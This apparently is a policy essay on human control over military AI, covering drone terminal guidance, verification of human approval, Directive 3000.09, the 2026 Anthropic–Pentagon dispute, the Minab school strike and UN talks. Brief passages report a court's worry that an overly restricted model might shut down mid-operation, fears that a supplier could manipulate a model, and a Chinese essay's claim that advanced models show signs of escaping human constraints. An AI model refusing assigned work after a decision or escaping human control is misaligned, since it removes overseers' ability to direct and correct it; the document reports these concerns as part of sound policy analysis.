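In Ukraine, jamming has probably done more than the need for speed to take operators out of the last seconds of an attack. Pilots steer small explosive drones by watching video from an onboard camera. The radio link weakens as the drone drops toward the ground, and a jammer near the target can cut it. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks a target on the screen while the link still works. Software then follows that part of the image and steers the drone into the target, even if the pilot loses the video.

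Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10 to 20 percent to around 70 to 80 percent. These are rough estimates from a fast-changing war, and no controlled test supports them. Crews may also save guided drones for targets the software can easily follow.

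Even half that improvement would be hard for an army to give up. Suppose a drone costs $500 and the guidance module adds $100. Without the module, at a hit rate of 15 percent, an army needs 6.7 drones per hit and spends about $3,300. With it, at 75 percent, the army needs 1.3 drones and spends $800. It also needs a fifth as many flights, which matters more than the money if trained pilots are scarce.

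With this kind of guidance, the pilot still decides whether to attack and what to hit. At 100 kilometers an hour, a drone covers the last 500 meters in 18 seconds, and with the link down, nobody can call it off if a child runs into the street. An artillery crew can't recall a shell either, and a shell may fly for more than a minute. So the guidance removes little of the control that armies had before drones, although the software may lose its target and follow something else. Letting the software choose the target from everything the camera sees would be a much bigger change. Reports of such drones have circulated since 2023, but there are no good figures on how often either army uses them.

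Both armies also counter jamming with drones that trail a fiber-optic cable. Jammers cannot cut this connection, so the pilot sees the target until impact and can turn the drone away. The cable adds weight, limits range and sometimes snags, but its wide use shows that an army can defeat jamming and keep a person in charge of the drone.

### Approval as a software setting

Suppose two rivals promise each other that a person will approve every target. This promise is harder to verify than a limit on missile silos, which satellites can count, because a drone that waits for approval may have the same camera, processor and explosive as one that doesn't. The difference can be one software setting, which an army could change the day after an inspection. A state that means to keep its promise still has to plan for a rival that won't, and in the race models, expecting a rival to break its promise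 can be enough to end restraint.

Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a partial solution in 2013. For each attack, the army would save a record of what the operator saw and ordered. It would keep this record secret but give an international body a digital fingerprint of it, a short code that reveals nothing about the contents. If someone later questioned an attack, the army would hand over the record, and the body could use the fingerprint to check that nobody had altered it.

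Inspectors could detect skipped approvals with few inspections if the army recorded every attack. Suppose it carried out 10,000 attacks and skipped approval in 5 percent of them. Inspectors who examined 20 at random would have a 64 percent chance of finding at least one violation. If it skipped approval in 1 percent, the chance would be 18 percent. But inspectors can sample only the attacks they know about, and an army at war would be very unlikely to let them choose which ones to examine.

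A genuine record of human approval also can't prove that the operator thought about the decision. In April 2024, the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported, citing intelligence officers, that staff had often spent about 20 seconds on each person whom an AI system marked as a target in Gaza, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The Israeli military denied relying on the system in this way and said its analysts had to examine targets independently. If the report is accurate, each of those attacks would have had such a record, and it would have been valid.

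Chatham House, a British think tank, judges that China can't accept any AI agreement that gives third parties access to a model's training or its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. Gubrud and Altmann's records would not require that access, so they are more realistic than inspecting the software itself. But whenever a state had to open a record, it would still reveal what its sensors can see.

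### Directive 3000.09

U.S. Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Senior officials must review most such weapons twice, before development and again before the armed forces receive them. The directive does not ban these weapons or require a person to approve each target.

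The exemptions from senior review closely follow the speed argument. Supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle are exempt, as are weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected. The second exemption covers the terminal guidance used in Ukraine. The deputy defense secretary can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

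The directive is internal policy, so a defense secretary can rewrite it without a vote in Congress, which has required only that the Pentagon report changes. It binds the secretary much less than the ranks below, because an officer who ignores it disobeys an order. A foreign government cannot enforce it and may never learn of a waiver.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, the Pentagon punished Anthropic for insisting on limits to the military's use of its Claude models. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts the dispute. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In fall 2025, the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to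 drop most restrictions but kept those two. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company that many other vendors had never raised such concerns, and gave it three days to accept the Pentagon's terms.

Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons on grounds of reliability, not principle. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, wrote that such weapons might prove critical to national defense, but that today's most advanced AI systems were not reliable enough to run them. He offered to work with the Pentagon on making the systems more reliable, but the Pentagon declined. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for autonomous weapons. It still refused to let a company write that limit into the contract.

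On February 27, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth then declared the company a supply-chain risk under two different laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that on September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority took seriously the possibility that an overly restricted model would shut down during an operation.

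The courts also judged the danger of sabotage differently. Lin found that Anthropic could not access its models once the government was running them. According to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, the appeals court thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would manipulate Claude's design. The two views are compatible on that point, because a supplier can shape a model before delivery even if it can't reach it afterwards. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree.

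Here the state made it expensive to keep a standard, the reverse of what a regulator can do in commerce. Anthropic's main contract with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years, while the company puts its losses from the designation in the billions. Other AI developers could see what the same two clauses might cost them. A buyer with several suppliers can also turn to whichever asks for the fewest limits, so it doesn't need to persuade any particular one.

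The Pentagon also has a reasonable argument. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes acting attorney general Todd Blanche as saying that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company." Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive. Anthropic agrees that operational decisions are the military's role and describes its exceptions as limits on broad areas of use. Both sides therefore defended human control but disagreed about which humans should set its limits.

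The clauses would have given little control in practice. According to Lin's order, Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. Anthropic had to trust its customer, and a rival government would know even less about that use. The dispute shows that the Pentagon refused to accept a supplier's limits, but it is not evidence that any American weapon chose its own targets.

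### The school in Minab

The United States and Israel began a war against Iran on February 28, 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, an AI-assisted targeting system from the software company Palantir, helped the American military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed about 120 children.

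The cause of the strike has not been publicly established. Press reports citing American officials attribute it to outdated intelligence, warnings that nobody acted on, and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26, almost nine months after the war began. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026), Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. The Next Web reported that Amodei said in June that a person makes the final decision, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

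The American military also says that people make the final decisions, which can be true even if the press reports are right. A person who approves a strike from an old record is in the loop, but the decision does not track the facts, because it would have been the same whether the building held soldiers or schoolchildren.

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Fifty officers working in parallel around the clock would have had 72 minutes for each target, which could be enough for a serious check, but the number of reviewers is not public. Planners had probably prepared many of the targets before the war, which would have allowed more time for review but also more time for the information to go out of date.

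Speed can increase the number of mistakes without making any single decision worse. Suppose one target file in 200 is wrong and reviewers catch half of the errors. A force that strikes 50 targets a day will hit a wrong one about every eight days. A force that strikes 1,000 a day will hit two or three wrong ones daily. To make no more mistakes than the slower force, the faster one would need to cut either the share of files that are wrong or the share of errors its reviewers miss to one-twentieth of its current level.

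### Attempts at a common minimum

States have agreed most easily to human control where it puts them at the least disadvantage. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries so far. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* takes it as proof that some progress is possible.

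Human control over the decision to launch nuclear weapons requires almost no labor, because leaders hope never to make that decision, whereas a lender makes a million decisions a year. Each side also has a reason to keep its promise of human control whatever the other does, since a mistaken launch could destroy the country that made it. The 2024 statement is also narrow, because it covers the decision to launch but not the assessment of warnings. In September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a satellite warning of five American missiles was false. His job was to assess the warning, not to decide whether to launch, so a state could replace him with software and still honor the statement.

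Rules for conventional weapons have been much harder to agree on. States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the convention's review conference ended on November 21, 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. A group of experts will draft an "instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether it will be binding. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported binding rules or were open to negotiating them. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia said existing law was sufficient.

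*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a critical account by a writer who favors a treaty, describes how the text changed during the final night of talks. The original proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. The "protocol" became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements." By about 2:00 in the morning, the draft no longer settled whether the result would be binding. By 3:30, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called the outcome a significant step forward, which is generous given that either the United States or Russia can still veto a binding result.

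States that want a treaty could write one elsewhere without the great powers, as they did for landmines in 1997. More than 160 states joined that treaty, which banned a weapon with real military uses, but the United States, Russia and China did not. In 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland announced that they would leave it because they feared Russia. All five had kept the ban for years while Russia was free to use mines, and they gave it up when the risk of war seemed high enough. A treaty on autonomous weapons without Russia would put these states in the same position. It could still restrain members that face no such threat and make the weapons less acceptable elsewhere.

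Chinese official language on control has become stronger. In November 2026, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published Qing Yuan's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Meet the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance"). Qing Yuan (2026) warns that automated command systems shorten decision time and that an algorithm's misjudgment could quickly escalate a conflict. Qing Yuan also sees gaps in the rules on responsibility for war crimes, says the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and could come to threaten human survival, and wants AI to remain under human control at all times. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes another Chinese statement, which calls on the world to ensure that "autonomous machine killing does not occur."

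The essay's practical proposals are more cautious than its warnings. It recommends long-term dialogue on autonomous weapons and suggests starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief. It blames unnamed countries' export controls and exclusive alliances for the loss of trust that blocks cooperation on military AI. In the UN talks, China has proposed to ban only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defines partly as weapons that cannot be stopped once they start. Few armies would want such a weapon, so the ban would barely constrain China or its rivals. The warnings are still evidence that Chinese officials see loss of control as a danger to China itself, and a shared risk of this kind can make restraint stable.

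### What the people targeted can ask for

The four standards mean different things to a state's own citizens and to the people its weapons are aimed at.

| Standard | What people inside the state can demand | What a person in the target area can demand |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | A commander who can direct and stop the weapon | An attacker who verifies the target and calls off the attack if it proves to be civilian |
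| Answerability | Reports to superiors, legislators and courts | No direct right to reasons |
| Contestability | Objections from military lawyers before a strike | Recognition of surrender, and protection for sites that others have registered |
| Outcome accountability | Discipline, prosecution or loss of office | A voluntary payment, or a claim by her own government |

A person who learns of a strike only when the missile arrives can't appeal the decision. The nearest substitute for contestability is to have someone else correct the target list in advance. Armed forces keep lists of places they must not strike, and a hospital or aid agency can ask to be on them. Such a list helps only if outsiders can easily report changes and the targeting software checks it every time. Running the list costs very little compared with the strikes it would prevent, and an army that doesn't want to bomb schools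 has no military reason to refuse it. The laws of war also protect a soldier who surrenders, which gives him a last chance to change the decision if the weapon can recognize surrender.

Human direction has not guaranteed answers or compensation either. In August 2021, Americans followed a car in Kabul for hours, then killed ten civilians, including seven children, with a drone strike. The Pentagon defended the strike until journalists investigated, then admitted the mistake, and in December announced that nobody would be punished. The families got an answer because reporters could reach the house. After a strike in hostile territory, families may wait much longer for an answer or never get one.

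Unlike a judgment-proof company, a state can pay for the harm it causes, but foreign victims usually can't force it to. Iran took the case of the *Vincennes* to the International Court of Justice, and in 1996, eight years after the attack, the United States paid the Iranian victims' families $61.8 million without admitting fault. That was roughly 0.02 percent of American military spending that year, so the prospect of such a payment would hardly change how a navy trains its crews. Individuals can face criminal charges, but prosecutors generally have to prove intent or recklessness. An officer who relied in good faith on an old record would probably be innocent, and automation increases the number of people who can say they relied on somebody else's system.

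### Why states defend control

In war, states defend human control more openly than any other standard, although approval of each decision is the first standard that competition threatens in commerce. The American directive, the nuclear statement and the essay in Qiushi all endorse some form of human control. Governments say much less about answering to the people they attack or compensating them.

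One reason is that review costs little compared with an expensive weapon. If five people paid $60 an hour spend an hour reviewing a strike with a $2 million missile, they add $300, or 0.015 percent, to the missile's cost. Another reason is that human control gives power to the state itself. A government wants its forces to follow its orders, whereas the other three standards would give foreigners a claim against it. A state also risks little by promising human control, because outsiders can't check whether it keeps the promise.

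States therefore defend something closer to command than to human control as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven define it. Command requires a weapon to respond to its commander's reasons, while their tracking condition would also require it to respond to the moral reasons for protecting the people in its path.

Even command becomes hard to maintain when weapons are cheap and numerous, mainly because it takes so many people. Ten minutes of an operator's time costs $10, only 2 percent of the price of a $500 drone. But an army that wants to send 1,000 drones at once with one pilot per drone needs 1,000 pilots, while an enemy whose software lets one person direct 50 drones needs only 20. Each of those 20 could still choose the area, the type of target and the time at which the attack must stop, but could not look at each target before a drone hit it.
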